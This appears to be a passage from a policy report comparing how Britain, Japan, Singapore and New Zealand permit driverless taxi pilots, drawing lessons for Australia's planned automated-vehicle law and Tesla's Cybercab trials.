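Britain has long let companies test automated vehicles on public roads with a safety driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a permit for passenger services without a driver. A company can apply for this permit even if it is still testing its vehicle.

In England, the transport secretary grants the permit, but a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The permit exempts the service from the usual taxi and private-hire laws, so the company can charge fares without a separate taxi licence. In Australia, Tesla would have to arrange its trial permit and passenger transport licence separately.

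The Act also requires the government to consider whether a pilot would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. A pilot using two-seat Cybercabs without wheelchair access could do poorly on this criterion.

Once the full law is in force, the government will be able to authorise vehicles as self-driving and hold a company responsible for how they drive, much as Australia plans to do under the AVSL. Under the Act, the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

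In June 2025, the UK government said people could book rides in driverless pilot programs from spring 2026, and that the full law would follow in the second half of 2027, according to Fortune (2025). The first rides came later, and in June 2026 Uber was still waiting for regulators to approve its London launch, according to Geo News' *London's first robotaxis 'expected in months'* (2026).

Uber finally started offering autonomous rides in London in early September with Wayve, a British company that, like Tesla, trains a neural network to drive. Lewis (2026) reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that the service uses electric Fords and that drivers remain on board. The service therefore doesn't yet test what happens without a driver.

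Waymo also planned to offer paid rides in London in 2026, after tests with safety drivers (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo says it will expand to Europe next year with London launch*). It wanted to go fully driverless under the British pilot scheme (National Technology News, *Waymo sets sights on London robotaxi launch in 2026 pilot*).

Press accounts conflict on whether Waymo has opened to the public in London or Tokyo. Information Age wrote in October 2026 that the service was available in both cities. But Lewis described Uber's September launch as the first in the UK, and Waymo's announcement with Toyota at the end of October does not mention public rides in either city. It is safer to treat both as test cities until Waymo or a regulator confirms that passengers can book rides there.

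### Japan, Singapore and New Zealand

The four countries drive on the left, as Australia does, but they let companies start in quite different ways.

| Country | Who approves | Is a safety driver required? | Can the company charge fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The transport secretary, in England, with the local taxi authority's consent | Not under a pilot permit | Yes, under a pilot permit |
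| Japan | The prefecture's public safety commission, plus the transport ministry for the vehicle | Not under a Level 4 permit, but someone must monitor the car | Yes, with a passenger transport licence |
| Singapore | The Land Transport Authority | Usually at first; the authority can agree to remove them | Depends on the service's approval |
| New Zealand | No special permit; the transport agency handles exemptions from vehicle standards | The law doesn't expressly require one | Ordinary passenger licensing rules apply |

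Japan changed its road traffic law in April 2023 to allow driverless Level 4 services, after companies had spent years testing cars with people on board. Progress since then has been slow for Waymo, which was testing in Tokyo by 2025 and whose Toyota fleet is due to begin with more tests in 2027. *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan* (Moon, 2026) also describes the next step as testing.

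Singapore passed a law in 2017 that let its government exempt automated vehicle trials from ordinary road rules. The government intended the arrangement to last five years, but trials continued well after that. The local transport companies Grab and ComfortDelGro are already involved, and Waymo plans to join them in 2028, according to AsiaOne's *Waymo's driverless Jaguar fleet to hit Singapore roads in 2028* (2026). Waymo is working with the transport ministry and the Land Transport Authority. Its Waymo in Singapore page offers updates, but rides are not yet available.

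If Waymo keeps to that date, its first service in Singapore will start more than a year after its announcement. Singapore is a small country whose government has been overseeing trials for almost a decade, so an Australian company or state starting from scratch could need at least as long.

New Zealand seems to have relied on its ordinary vehicle and road laws instead of passing a special law for self-driving cars. That makes testing fairly simple for a car that meets the usual standards, and may help explain why Tesla took Cybercabs with steering wheels there. The country's public accident scheme also covers injuries regardless of who caused them, so an injured pedestrian would not have to wait for Tesla and a safety driver to settle a dispute. But without dedicated rules, it is less clear who would be responsible for a large driverless fleet, so New Zealand is a better model for a small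 test than for a commercial service.

### Did pilots speed up the law?

When Britain announced its early pilots, it kept the second half of 2027 as the date for the full law. The pilots would let companies start more than a year sooner, but the government still had to write the remaining rules. The delay to Uber's launch suggests that setting up a pilot scheme can take longer than ministers expect.

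Japan's tests may have helped officials write its 2023 law, though it is hard to know whether the law would have come later without them. Singapore's temporary arrangement outlasted its original term. An interim scheme can reduce the pressure on ministers to finish a permanent one, because companies can already operate.

Tesla can reasonably cite Britain as a precedent for starting before a full law is in force, but the British Parliament had already passed the Act that authorised the pilots and set out who would be responsible later. Australia has not published its bill, though it has state trial laws that could allow a small driverless service now without copying the British scheme.

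Britain's combined permit for running driverless vehicles and charging fares may be the most useful feature for Australia to copy. A state could similarly handle a company's trial permit and passenger licence in one application. This would save Tesla time without lowering the safety requirements.

A trial could also help with the AVSL if governments used it to answer questions the law has to settle, such as how police stop a car with nobody inside or how much help remote staff should be allowed to give. Tesla would have to report the results while officials were still drafting the law, so a trial that began late in 2027 might be too late.
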